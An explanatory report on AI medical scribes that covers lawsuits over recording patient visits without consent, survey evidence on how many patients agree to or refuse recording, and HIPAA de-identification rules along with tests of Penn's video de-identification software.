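On 8 April 2026 three patients, Christina Washington, Dennis Gueretta and Rebecca Matulic, sued Sutter Health and two MemorialCare organisations in federal court in northern California. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), their lawyers allege that the patients received no clear notice that an AI platform would record them and send the audio elsewhere. The patients claim invasion of privacy and violations of the federal Wiretap Act, California's unfair competition law and the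 same two California laws as in Saucedo. A provider responded in a statement in HIPAA Journal that technology in its clinics is "carefully evaluated".

The lawyers argue that Abridge "necessarily intercepts the communications at the moment they occur", because the audio goes to outside servers for processing. A hospital would answer that the doctor recorded the visit and Abridge only supplied the equipment. On that view, Abridge is a tool, like a tape recorder on the desk, and only the doctor and patient took part in the conversation. If Abridge is instead an outsider, a company was listening in and may need the patient's permission. Abridge could in principle be a participant, but that description fits an AI receptionist better, because nobody in the room is talking to an AI scribe.

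California's federal judges have used two tests to decide whether a vendor that processes a conversation is a third party to it. Under the "extension" approach, a vendor that only collects and processes the conversation for its client is an extension of that client. Under the "capability" approach, the vendor is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant to Proceed* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about software that takes pizza orders, and refused to dismiss the eavesdropping claims on 11 August 2025.

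A case against Otter.ai involves a product closer to an AI scribe, since it listens to online meetings and transcribes them. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a California federal judge let claims of real-time interception, third-party eavesdropping and collection of voice data go ahead. The judge dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. Patients in an exam room should find that expectation easier to allege. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so neither ruling is a finding that the company did anything wrong.

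A strict capability test could make ordinary online services count as eavesdroppers, because much modern software runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor could technically look at the data. But the tape recorder comparison is also poor, since the manufacturer of a tape recorder doesn't receive a copy of the tape. A sensible compromise would be to look at what the contract allows. UChicago Medicine and CPCMG both use Abridge, but only CPCMG allows secondary use, so Abridge could count as a third party at CPCMG and as a tool at UChicago Medicine.

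Whether the vendor is a tool or a separate listener matters less for a California patient whose doctor never asked for consent. The all-party rule binds participants too, so a doctor who secretly used a tape recorder would also break the law. The distinction matters more when the patient has agreed to something like Abridge's suggested script. If Abridge is a tool, her consent probably covers whatever is needed to draft the note, but if it is a separate listener, she may never have agreed to it, because nobody mentioned it.

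The vendor's role also affects the medical confidentiality claim. California's confidentiality act has an exception for companies that process medical data on a provider's behalf, and hospitals will presumably rely on it. They may also argue that they complied with HIPAA, but the law firm Alston & Bird warns that compliance isn't a complete defence to suits like this one.

The federal wiretap claim looks weaker, because the doctor agreed to the recording. The exception for recordings made with a criminal or wrongful purpose applied to the chiropractor in *Hollern*, but it much less clearly covers a hospital that wanted help with its notes. The Sutter plaintiffs also allege that the providers wanted to capture more billable services. This is plausible, since Abridge (2025) advertised "billable notes" when announcing its rollout at Sharp, but wanting to bill for work actually done is not a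 crime.

If the patients lose their federal claim, they might have to start again in a state court. Their lawyers base the federal court's jurisdiction on the two sides coming from different states, but they describe all three patients and all the named defendants as Californian.

### The Pennsylvania and Ohio suits

The Pennsylvania case is against Allegheny Health Network, a Pittsburgh health system whose parent is Highmark Health. In *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, O'Brien (2026) reported on 5 November that the recently filed suit accuses health providers of breaking the state's wiretapping law by using AI. Pennsylvania generally requires all-party consent, so the plaintiffs' legal theory is much like the one in California. The report also links the case to emotional distress and unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense.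 No response from the health system has been reported.

Rulings on hospital websites give some idea of how such claims might fare because, as Alston & Bird point out, plaintiffs have used the same statutes against website tracking. Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row* reports that a federal judge allowed a state wiretap claim and six others to proceed against Warren General Hospital, which had allegedly passed website visitors' private health information to Meta and others. But in a similar dispute, Washington's Supreme Court held that the state's privacy act doesn't stop Seattle Children's Hospital from using Meta's tracking tool on its public website, according to Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*.

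Neither ruling applies straightforwardly to the exam room. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether browsing a public website is a private communication, but a conversation with a doctor behind a closed door is much more clearly private. On the other hand, a scribe, unlike a website tracker, does something the patient's own doctor wants done for her care.

The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital focuses more on what happened after the recording. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported on 27 November that a mother suing as Jane Doe had filed a complaint in federal court. She alleges that "no one told them, before or during the visit" that Abridge was listening. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that her two children had received care that included mental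 health services. She also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products, turning families' private disclosures into "raw materials". She wants damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool.

Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so the product-improvement claim probably matters more to Doe than it would to a plaintiff in California. She also claims that the hospital failed to get parents' proper consent to Abridge's use of the recordings, and in some cases did not mention the training of AI models. So even a parent who knew about the scribe could have a complaint.

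Dayton Children's told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations and uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. The technology could comply with HIPAA and still leave the complaint unanswered, because HIPAA doesn't require parents' permission for training on de-identified recordings. In 2020 Abridge said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from consenting patients, but Sisson could not establish whether it now also trains on recordings that hospitals send it.

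No court is known to have certified a class in any of these suits. A judge certifies a class after deciding that the patients' claims are alike enough to try together, and until then the named plaintiffs represent only themselves. Van Alstin writes that the Dayton case "has been awarded class-action status", but WHIO had reported it as a new filing two days earlier, and judges take months or years to certify a class.

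| Case | Court and date | Provider's response | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare | San Diego Superior Court, filed 26 November 2025 | No comment on the litigation | Proposed | No published ruling |
| Washington v. Sutter Health | Federal court, northern California, filed 8 April 2026 | Defends its technology as carefully evaluated | Proposed | No published ruling |
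| Allegheny Health Network | Pennsylvania, reported 5 November 2026 | None reported | Proposed | Recently filed |
| Doe v. Dayton Children's Hospital | Federal court, reported 27 November 2026 | Strongly disputes the allegations | Proposed | Recently filed |
| Raphael (The Vancouver Clinic) | Washington State, 2026 | Opposed giving access | None | Judge ruled against the patient |

Consent will make it difficult to certify a class. If doctors asked for consent in different words, or some didn't ask, a hospital can argue that the court would have to examine every visit separately. Saucedo's claim about automatic consent statements helps him because a sentence that software added to everyone's chart would be common to the whole class. Few patients would sue alone for $5,000, so a refusal to certify could end most of these disputes without a court deciding whether the recording was lawful.

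### A patient asks for the recording

In March 2026 an automated scribe listened as Gail Renee Raphael met with her primary care doctor for the last time, in a telehealth visit with The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. Raphael wanted the recording and asked a court for an injunction.

The judge ruled that she had no right to it. According to the American Medical Association, the judge reasoned that exam-room audio serves an administrative purpose and is similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. The reasoning depends on an exception in Washington's health records law. Patients can generally see and copy their health information, but a provider can refuse if it compiled the information and uses it solely for administration, quality assurance, peer review or litigation.

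The ruling is defensible because the clinic made the recording to produce a note, and the patient can have the note. Doctors have long thrown away their rough notes after writing up a visit, and few people thought patients were losing part of their record. A right to the audio might also lead clinics to delete it sooner, or to keep and catalogue far more of it than they want.

But a recording contains everything the patient said, not just what the doctor thought worth jotting down, so it is the best evidence of whether the signed note is right. If the woman with headaches remembers telling her doctor about blurred vision and the note doesn't mention it, the audio could show whether she did, but under the Washington ruling only the clinic could check it.

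The recording of Saucedo's visit could help show whether his doctor asked for consent. It would contain the question if the doctor asked after starting the app, but might not if the doctor never mentioned the app. A lawsuit can only force a hospital to hand over evidence that still exists. Saucedo sued about four months after his visit, and the clinic had allegedly said the file would last about one month. Unless someone preserved the recording when he complained, it was probably gone by the time he sued.

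Because the exception covers quality assurance and peer review, a clinic could perhaps analyse a recording to score the doctor, giving the doctor's manager access to the patient's words, and still refuse to give the recording to the patient. Training a vendor's product is harder to fit under any permitted purpose. If the clinic allowed that, a patient could argue that the clinic no longer used the recording *solely* for administration and so could no longer refuse to release it.

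This is one judge's interpretation of one state's law, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. Patients in England already have a right to a copy of the audio while it exists. In Washington, a patient who wants a copy could ask to record the visit herself, but she would need the doctor's agreement because the state requires all parties to consent to a recording. A clinic would have some trouble justifying a refusal if it had just asked her to agree to its own recording.

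### What the cases can establish

Lawsuits can expose failures that a survey would miss. Saucedo discovered by reading his own chart that software might be writing the consent statement itself, which a researcher asking patients whether they mind an AI scribe would be unlikely to learn. Lawsuits also show which legal arguments survive a first challenge. So far that evidence comes mostly from cases about pizza orders, online meetings and hospital websites, and the main scribe cases could still turn out differently.

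Lawsuits can't show how often clinics fail to ask patients for consent. Patients who don't read their notes may never learn that anyone recorded them, so lawsuits could represent a small fraction of the failures. They could also overstate the problem, because lawyers have good reason to look for large health systems in states with fixed damages, where a few visits without consent can produce a claim on behalf of 100,000 people. More than 200 care settings use Abridge, so it would turn up often in lawsuits anyway, and the four suits over it don't show that its customers are worse at asking than other clinics.

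Even if every allegation were true, the lawsuits wouldn't show how often visits are recorded without consent. The recordings wouldn't give a reliable count either, because a careful clinician asks for consent before starting the app, so the audio doesn't include the question. Measuring the rate would require observing a random sample of visits, or asking patients as they leave whether anyone had told them about the recording.

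## What patients agree to in surveys and in clinics

Estimates of how many patients would refuse an AI scribe range from one in 200, at Kaiser Permanente's clinics in Northern California, to nearly half, in a survey of patients at NYU Langone, a health system in New York. Both figures may be accurate, because the two groups faced very different requests, and some of the Kaiser patients may have seen only a notice.

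### The same patients, told more

For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Katharine Lawrence and colleagues shadowed and interviewed 18 NYU Langone clinicians who were trying out an AI scribe in 2024. They also surveyed 103 of the health system's patients through Dscout, a commercial research app, paying each $30 for an hour. All the patients said they had been to a visit where the clinician used an AI scribe.

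Three-quarters of the 103 patients were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 59.2 percent didn't want their data shared with the vendor, so at least 35 patients held both views. These views conflict for most scribes, which have to send the conversation to the vendor's servers to produce a note. Some of these patients probably imagined software that ran on the doctor's computer.

The survey also included two consent requests. When the request gave basic information about the technology, 84 patients (81.6 percent) agreed, compared with 57 (55.3 percent) when it also disclosed the AI features, the data storage and the involvement of a company. A patient who hears only the basic version could easily picture a dictation machine. From the fuller version, she learns that software will process what she says, that a copy will be kept after the visit, and that a business outside the clinic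 is involved. Abridge's suggested script also leaves out the storage and the company.

Because all three details were presented together, the result can't show which one put people off. The patients' comments suggest that the company mattered a good deal. One patient was "pretty uncomfortable with a for-profit AI company" having access to the audio, and another said they would never see a doctor who used AI in this way.

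Both percentages are out of all 103 patients, so the same people apparently answered both versions, and the drop can't come from one group being more suspicious than the other. But a patient who reads a second, longer request may take the extra detail as a warning. NYU Langone's policy also requires verbal consent at each visit, so most of these patients had presumably already said yes to a real doctor, yet nearly half declined after reading a fuller description of the same kind of tool.

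The sample was young (37 on average) and English-speaking. Four in five had finished college, and nearly half had household incomes of at least $100,000. Participants had volunteered for paid research on an app, which might attract people who are relaxed about sharing data. Some of the questions were also hypothetical, so refusing had no consequences. Another clinic might not see the same 26-point drop, but fuller disclosure would very likely still make some difference.

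Nearly all the patients said it would matter to their decision how the clinic used the audio, where it went and who could listen. Many of the clinicians didn't know how the data was stored or secured. One physician had learned that the product team would keep recordings for up to a year and study the transcripts, and wasn't comfortable with that.

### Fewer than one refusal in 200

Lawrence and colleagues cite a report by Kaiser's own researchers that fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused the AI scribe when clinics followed a standard notification procedure, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. The rate comes from a rollout in which, according to Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 physicians used the scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. If the rate holds for all those visits, there were fewer than 13,000 refusals.

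It is less clear what the patients were responding to. Kaiser's account of the rollout says only that patients "are informed" of the scribe. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes posters and a one-page handout, and says doctors obtained consent before using the tool. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* also says clinicians seek the patient's approval before recording. Any of these descriptions could fit a doctor who mentions that the phone is helping with the notes and waits a second for an objection. A patient who walks past a poster and says nothing also counts as not having refused.

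Kaiser received 118 responses to a survey of patients whose visits had used a scribe. Two-thirds were comfortable with the technology, 26 percent were neutral and 8 percent felt some discomfort. Discomfort was therefore at least 16 times as common as refusal, even among people whose visits had gone ahead with the scribe. The ratio is rough because the 8 percent is only nine or ten people, but evidently some patients who dislike being recorded don't say so.

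The low refusal rate does show that a clinic can let patients say no without creating much extra work. If one patient in 200 declines, a doctor who sees 28 patients a week has to write a note without the tool about once every seven weeks. The rate also shows that few patients object strongly enough to interrupt the start of a visit. It doesn't show whether the rest understood where the audio went. It also doesn't show that they would accept secondary use, because Kaiser was asking about notes. Kaiser also had less to disclose than some other health systems. It says that it doesn't keep the audio, and AMA reports that Kaiser wanted a product that didn't need its patients' data for training.

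### Asking to film the visit

*Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* (Al Zahidy, Guevara Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, in which researchers film whole endocrinology visits with a 360-degree camera to create a dataset for AI research. Between January and August 2025, 212 of the 281 patients they approached (75 percent) agreed to take part, as did 35 of 36 clinicians.

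Five research staff, none of them clinicians, recruit the patients. They check the day's schedule and approach eligible patients in the exam room with a script approved by an ethics board. Following the script, they explain that the study is about how patients and clinicians communicate, that a device will record video and audio, that the patient can pause or stop the recording at any time, and that care doesn't depend on taking part. They then ask whether the patient would like to hear more, so someone who is unsure can say yes without committing. Patients who want to take part sign a consent form on a tablet.

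This is gentler than having a doctor ask just before recording, but the script isn't quite neutral. It includes the reassurance that "most people forget about it after a few minutes". It also doesn't mention AI, although the researchers want to train AI models on the recordings and plan to run emotion-detection software on the footage. A patient would have to learn this from the consent form or by asking.

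Only adults who can consent in English are eligible. Staff exclude people with cognitive impairment, people who need an interpreter and people who aren't mainly responsible for managing their own care. Clinics can therefore learn little from the 75 percent figure about the patients whose consent is hardest to get right.

Adult guests must agree aloud before recording starts. Staff don't record the visit if a child is in the room or if a guest refuses, even if the patient has signed the consent form. Patients who agreed at an earlier visit need only confirm aloud that they are still comfortable, and they sign again only if the study's procedures change. If a patient declines, staff don't ask again that day, but they may ask at a later visit unless the patient has refused permanently. Staff log the reasons for refusals, which could eventually help researchers tell whether patients objected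 to the camera, the research or something else.

Of the 212 visits with consent to record, 162 (76 percent) produced a complete video, short of the project's target of more than 90 percent. Camera faults, reluctant guests and patients who stopped the recording could each explain part of the gap.

Nearly all the clinicians agreed, which is encouraging for research, particularly since patients also rate the clinician's empathy after each visit. But the researchers work in the same division as the clinicians they recruited, so some may have agreed because they trusted their colleagues or because refusing would have been awkward. The researchers also promise on the survey form that nobody outside their team will see the answers. Clinicians might respond quite differently if a manager wanted the same recordings.

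### Why the figures are so far apart

| Setting | What patients faced | Who asked | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Notice or request to record a visit for the note | Signs, handouts, clinicians | Under 0.5% |
| NYU Langone, brief version | Survey question with basic information | Research app | 18.4% |
| NYU Langone, expanded version | Survey question with AI features, storage and company disclosed | Research app | 44.7% |
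| Mayo Clinic | Real request to film a visit for research | Research staff | 25% |

Mayo's patients had several reasons to refuse that Kaiser's didn't. Video captures patients' faces and bodies as well as their words, and a research study offers them nothing in return, whereas a scribe may get them more of the doctor's attention. Mayo's patients also had to sign to agree, so those who said nothing weren't counted as consenting. Given these differences, 75 percent is high. In Observer, another project that records visits for research, 61 percent of patients agreed.

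Mayo's patients could also refuse without disappointing their doctor, because a researcher asked for their consent. One NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" For the same reason, an NYU patient suggested that the front desk ask instead. Others in the NYU study preferred the doctor to ask just before pressing record, because asking any earlier felt "sneaky".

Kaiser and Mayo differ in all these ways at once, so the difference between their refusal rates doesn't show the separate effects of video, research or who asks. The NYU comparison is more informative because only the content of the request changed, although the answers didn't affect anyone's real visit. A health system could measure this effect in real visits fairly cheaply by randomly assigning clinic days to a brief or an expanded script and counting the refusals.

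### Whether anyone asked

A clinic's refusal rate also depends on which patients its doctors ask. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of those, 89 (63 percent) routinely sought consent. One GP who didn't said a scribe was no different from a Dictaphone, which had never required consent. Another cited notices around the practice, on the consulting room doors and on the desks. NHS England asks for each patient to be told, and a notice on a door is a poor substitute for that.

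Of the 89 doctors who did ask, 79 estimated that no more than 10 percent of patients declined, and the other ten evidently didn't put it that low. These are estimates rather than counts. A doctor who estimated 10 percent or less might have had no refusals at all, but the estimates are also consistent with a refusal rate many times higher than Kaiser's.

Results from New Zealand were similar. *Experience with AI scribes in NZ primary care* (Ballantyne) reports a survey from early 2024 in which 59 percent of respondents said they got patients' consent and 66 percent said they had read the product's terms and conditions. Those who had not read the terms would have had trouble telling patients what the vendor could do with their words.

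Even a health system that requires consent may not learn how many patients refuse. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health in which clinicians had to get verbal consent and document it in the note. The 79 clinicians who finished the pilot produced more than 25,000 notes with the scribe, but the study didn't record refusals. A consent rate calculated from those notes would be close to 100 percent, because patients who refused wouldn't have a scribe note.

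Doctors also choose whom to ask. Some NYU clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like the scribe. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, one physician usually leaves the scribe off and doesn't mention it in very sensitive appointments with patients who haven't encountered it before, to spare them more stress. This is considerate and probably good practice, but it leaves the patients most likely to refuse out of the count. A low refusal rate can therefore partly reflect doctors' choices about whom to ask.

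Another reason not to ask is the time it takes. Fifteen of the 17 Toronto doctors described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a burden. One who worked in a rural walk-in clinic estimated that explaining it to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10 to 15 minute visit, whereas a practised request to a patient who already knows the tool might take half a minute. The scribe may not save enough time to make up for this. According to Kaiser, the nearly 16,000 hours saved were spread over roughly the first year of its rollout, not ten weeks as Ekstrom's article says. That is only two or three minutes a week for the average physician, so one careful explanation could use up the week's saving.

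### Attitudes before and after meeting a scribe

UC Davis Health in California emailed a survey to 9,171 patients before introducing an AI scribe, and about 1,900 responded (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*). According to UC Davis Health (2025), 48 percent thought an AI scribe would be a good solution to doctors typing during visits, 33 percent were neutral and 19 percent had concerns. Thirty-nine percent worried about mistakes in the notes, 13 percent about privacy and 13 percent about being recorded.

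The UC Davis patients seem less worried about their data than the NYU patients, but the two surveys asked different questions. Most people have seen software make mistakes, but those who haven't heard about a vendor's servers are unlikely to bring them up. A clinic that relied only on the UC Davis figures might use its thirty seconds with the patient to explain that the doctor checks every note, and not mention how the data is stored.

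The UC Davis patients wanted to hear about the scribe early, ideally when booking or checking in. Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout* reports that 57 percent preferred to hear about it in person, while 45 percent found email acceptable. In response, the health system prioritised in-person discussions and set recordings to be deleted within ten days. Focus groups in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also favoured early notice. One participant wanted to "know about it, think about it, review it" before deciding, and a request in the exam room leaves little time for that.

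In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, 26 of the 54 patients who answered a waiting-room questionnaire at an English fracture clinic in 2026 said they were likely or very likely to accept an AI scribe. Another 13 were unlikely or very unlikely to accept one, and 15 were neutral. Two-thirds wanted clinicians to ask for consent at every visit, and only six would have given it once for all future visits, but 13 would rather not be told about the scribe. A doctor's recommendation would have made 19 patients more likely to agree and six less likely, which suggests that some patients notice pressure and resist it.

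The two surveys found different age patterns. At UC Davis, patients under 30 were more sceptical than older patients. In the fracture clinic, eight of the 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred that doctors not use the technology, compared with none of the 15 aged 45 to 59. With groups this small, a few different respondents could have changed the pattern, so clinics shouldn't guess a patient's answer from her age.

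Patients whose clinicians used an AI scribe during a visit mostly report that the visit went well. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of an outpatient trial, 59 percent said the scribe had a positive effect on their visit, and 68 percent said the clinician spent more time speaking directly with them. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 24 of 39 patients would recommend the tool for other doctors. These answers are useful evidence because the patients were describing their own visits.

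Satisfaction surveys tend to miss the people who objected. Six of the 45 eligible patients in the second study gave no answers, because they declined or their doctor considered them unsuitable. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, one of the largest evaluations, also found that most patients considered the tool helpful and wanted it at future visits. But most of its respondents were 70 or older, it gives no response rate, and its questions didn't cover privacy or trust. A patient can report that her doctor looked at her more without knowing that a vendor will hold the transcript for a month.

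### What patients leave out

Patients who don't want to refuse a recording can agree to it and then say less. For a routine physical examination, 63.1 percent of the NYU patients said a scribe wouldn't change how they behaved. But 35.0 percent said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8 percent about sexual health and 51.5 percent about illicit activity. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient was "terrified" that information about women's health could be collected and used against her.

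The fracture clinic patients were less worried. Sixteen of 54 agreed that they would be less open about their concerns, while 24 disagreed. Some of the difference may be because they were waiting to be seen about injuries, which few people feel a need to hide.

Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors also suspected that some patients held back. One described a man with a very sensitive problem who didn't want it recorded, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man objected to "somebody else" forming an opinion or writing a note about him. If so, keeping the recording for less time or securing it better wouldn't have helped. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), an analysis of online posts, one person reported refusing to have conversations with a therapist recorded because it felt uncomfortable. People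 who post about such things are not a random sample, but the NYU figures would also lead us to expect refusals in therapy.

Patients can be harmed if they hold back information while being recorded. UTHealth Houston's *Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?* gives the example of a patient who lost a job, could no longer afford a medicine and stopped taking it three months ago. With a recording running, the patient might say only "I've missed a few doses." The doctor could then add a second drug when the problem was the price of the first. The note and transcript would both accurately record what the patient said, so neither would reveal the omission.

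A scribe could also make patients more forthcoming. A Toronto doctor reported that patients with mental health problems felt more heard once the typing stopped, and a clinician in the outpatient trial valued being able to keep eye contact in conversations about domestic violence. Some patients may care more about the doctor looking at them than about a phone on the desk. Harvey and colleagues found almost no change in the share of patients who said their clinician had definitely listened carefully. Among frequent users of the scribe, it was 92.6 percent before the pilot and 93.2 percent during it. However, patients could give the same answer whether or not they had kept something back.

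All of this evidence is what patients predict about themselves and what doctors suspect about patients. People are often wrong about how they will behave, and a doctor can't reliably notice what a patient didn't say. Recordings can't show what patients held back either, since they contain only what patients were willing to say while being recorded. In a better test, patients would privately list the topics they hope to raise before the visit begins. Among patients willing to be seen with or without the scribe, clinics could then use it in a random half of the visits and ask everyone afterwards which topics they had left out.

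## Tests of removing identities from recorded visits

Vendors and researchers who reuse recordings often say that they remove patients' identities first. Current software removes most names, dates and faces but misses some, and a conversation about someone's life can identify that person even after every name is removed.

### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA gives clinics two ways to de-identify health information, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. One, known as Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, places smaller than a state (apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes), all parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89. Voice prints and full-face photographs "and any comparable images" are also on the list and matter most for recordings.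 The last of the 18 kinds is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The list doesn't define a voice print, so a lawyer could argue that ordinary audio contains none until someone measures the voice and extracts one. Sharing raw recordings on that basis would be risky, since a recognisable voice might also count as a unique characteristic.

Safe Harbor also requires that the clinic have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. If a clinic knows that a record describes a former president of the state university, deleting the name isn't enough. But HHS interprets actual knowledge narrowly. A clinic doesn't gain it by reading studies of re-identification, even if the researchers worked with similar data. HHS does acknowledge that a doctor's account of a patient's history or lifestyle may readily identify the patient, and a transcript usually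 contains far more of this detail than a note.

The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides that there is only a "very small" risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient, and documents the reasons. HHS sets no numerical limit for that risk and requires no particular qualification. Because the expert considers who will receive the data, the same transcripts might be approved for a research team on a secure server but not for public release. Some experts also set an expiry date for their conclusions, since technology and public data change. This route suits conversations better, because an expert can consider whether a story about a brother's job and drinking would identify a family, which no list of identifiers covers. But the protection depends on the expert's judgment, and the organisation that wants to share the data chooses the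 expert.

HHS says that neither de-identification route reduces the risk of re-identification to zero. HIPAA still lets the holder use or share de-identified data for any purpose, although other laws may apply. This is why de-identification matters in the lawsuits over vendor training. A vendor that sells the data doesn't have to make buyers promise not to identify anyone. HIPAA does require that promise for a "limited data set", which can keep towns and full dates and which researchers can receive under a signed agreement. A clinic sharing de-identified recordings could ask recipients for the same promise.

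### Whose identity the list covers

The Safe Harbor list covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The clinic would therefore have to remove the name of the headache patient's brother, even though he wasn't in the room. The list doesn't cover identifiers of friends who live outside the patient's household.

HHS confirms that HIPAA's Safe Harbor method for de-identifying records has no explicit requirement to remove the names of clinicians or other staff. A transcript can include the doctor's full name and still meet Safe Harbor, unless the clinic knows that the name would help identify the patient. By the same reasoning, Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove doesn't cover the doctor's voice or face. HIPAA would not prevent a vendor from publishing a dataset of de-identified visits that ranked named doctors by how often they interrupted,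 though a contract or another law might.

Clinicians who agree to the reuse of "de-identified" recordings should therefore ask whether their own identities will be removed as well as their patients'. Removing clinicians' names may not be enough to hide who they are in a small clinic, where a manager might recognise most of the doctors from a page of dialogue.

### A hundred filmed visits at Penn

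The University of Pennsylvania's Observer project went further than Safe Harbor requires, because it let clinicians as well as patients decide how much of their identity to hide. *Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first 100 filmed primary care visits. A camera in the room records everyone, and the clinician and a willing patient can also wear cameras on their foreheads. The researchers link the footage to the patient's health record and to a log of what the clinician did on the computer.

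Before recording anything, the researchers consulted a group of patients and relatives and a group of clinic staff. The patients were enthusiastic and suggested that patients should wear a camera too, and that the researchers should ask patients as well as clinicians about each visit. The staff were more cautious. The researchers had planned to have clinicians watch and comment on their own recordings, but clinicians were uncomfortable seeing themselves on video, so the project used a short survey instead.

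Thirteen clinicians from four clinics enrolled. The researchers then approached 210 of their patients, and 129 agreed. Illness, rescheduling and logistical problems kept 29 of them from being filmed. Everyone who took part, including companions, signed a consent form and had choices about blurring their face and disguising their voice. Patients could also ask for other parts of their body to be blurred. Footage that shows an unblurred face can't meet Safe Harbor, so anyone sharing it would need another legal basis, such as the patient's written authorisation.

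Clinicians reported that filming had no effect in 95 of the 100 visits, so Johnson and colleagues' conclusion that it did not affect the experience of the visit is mostly true. But one clinician reported a negative effect in four of six visits, without giving details. That clinician's average satisfaction rating for the six visits was 4.2 out of 5, above the overall clinician average of 3.94, so no one could have detected the problem from the satisfaction scores.

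The 13 clinicians also contributed unequally to the 100 visits. One contributed 21 and four contributed one each. A doctor deciding whether to be filmed would probably find the share of clinicians who had a bad experience (one in 13) more useful than the share of visits that went worse (four in 100). The share of clinicians could be higher among doctors in general, because these 13 had volunteered.

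### From footage to a shareable file

The Penn researchers built their own software to de-identify the recordings. *MedVidDeID* (Mopidevi, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the software on 9.9 hours of simulated visits, containing about 72,000 words and more than a million video frames. The software works in six stages, which we can illustrate by imagining that the visit about headaches had been filmed.

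**Transcription.** Speech recognition produces a transcript with speaker labels, as in an AI scribe, and records when each word begins and ends. In the test it got 18.4 percent of words wrong or left them out. If the brother is called Neil and the program writes "kneel", the next stage has no name to find in the transcript, but anyone playing the audio can still hear it.

The program Philter uses rules and dictionaries to replace names, dates and places with labels. Penn added its own clinic names, staff names and record number formats to Philter. The program was designed for written notes and works less well on speech, in which people interrupt each other and use informal expressions.

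The software uses the times from the first stage to cover each redacted word with a tone. The researchers chose a tone because silence could be mistaken for a meaningful pause. The software then randomly changes the pitch and timbre of the remaining speech without changing its speed.

Another program blurs video. It finds the people in each frame and tracks 17 points on each body, including the nose, eyes and ears. If the doctor briefly blocks the camera's view of the patient's face while examining her, the software uses the frames before and after to estimate where the face is. It can blur only the faces, or blur the whole picture and draw stick figures over the people. Blurring only the faces leaves tattoos, name badges and computer screens visible, and these also need to be hidden.

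**Recombination.** The software puts the altered sound and pictures back together and corrects any delay between them.

In the manual check, one person watches and listens to the processed recording, and a second person removes any identifying details that remain. Mopidevi and colleagues tried using a second face detector to flag frames that needed attention, but its precision and recall were both around 3 percent, so it missed nearly all the exposed faces and nearly all its alarms were false.

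De-identifying a 15-minute video entirely by hand took 137 minutes. With the software, it took 100 minutes when only faces were blurred and 49 minutes when the whole picture was blurred. Penn chose to blur the whole picture by default.

### What the 91 percent measures

The project has published several success rates, which count different things.

| Rate | What it counts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
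| 50% | Recordings that passed the first round, with only faces blurred | 40 simulated |
| 97.5% | Recordings that passed the first round, with the whole picture blurred | 40 simulated |
| 7.3% | Video frames that people had to correct | 9.9 hours, simulated |
| 0.17% | Words that revealed identifying information | 9.9 hours, simulated |
| 91% | Video frames de-identified without human help | First 11 hours of clinical visits |

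Johnson and colleagues give the 91 percent figure as a "video de-identification rate" but don't define it. The table's description comes from Penn Engineering's *New Video Dataset to Advance AI for Health Care* (2025), which puts the rate at more than 90 percent of frames. If that is right, the software left about an hour of the 11 hours for people to correct, equivalent to 54 seconds of a ten-minute visit. One clear frame is enough to show a face. The rate also leaves out the audio and doesn't measure how many patients a determined stranger could identify.

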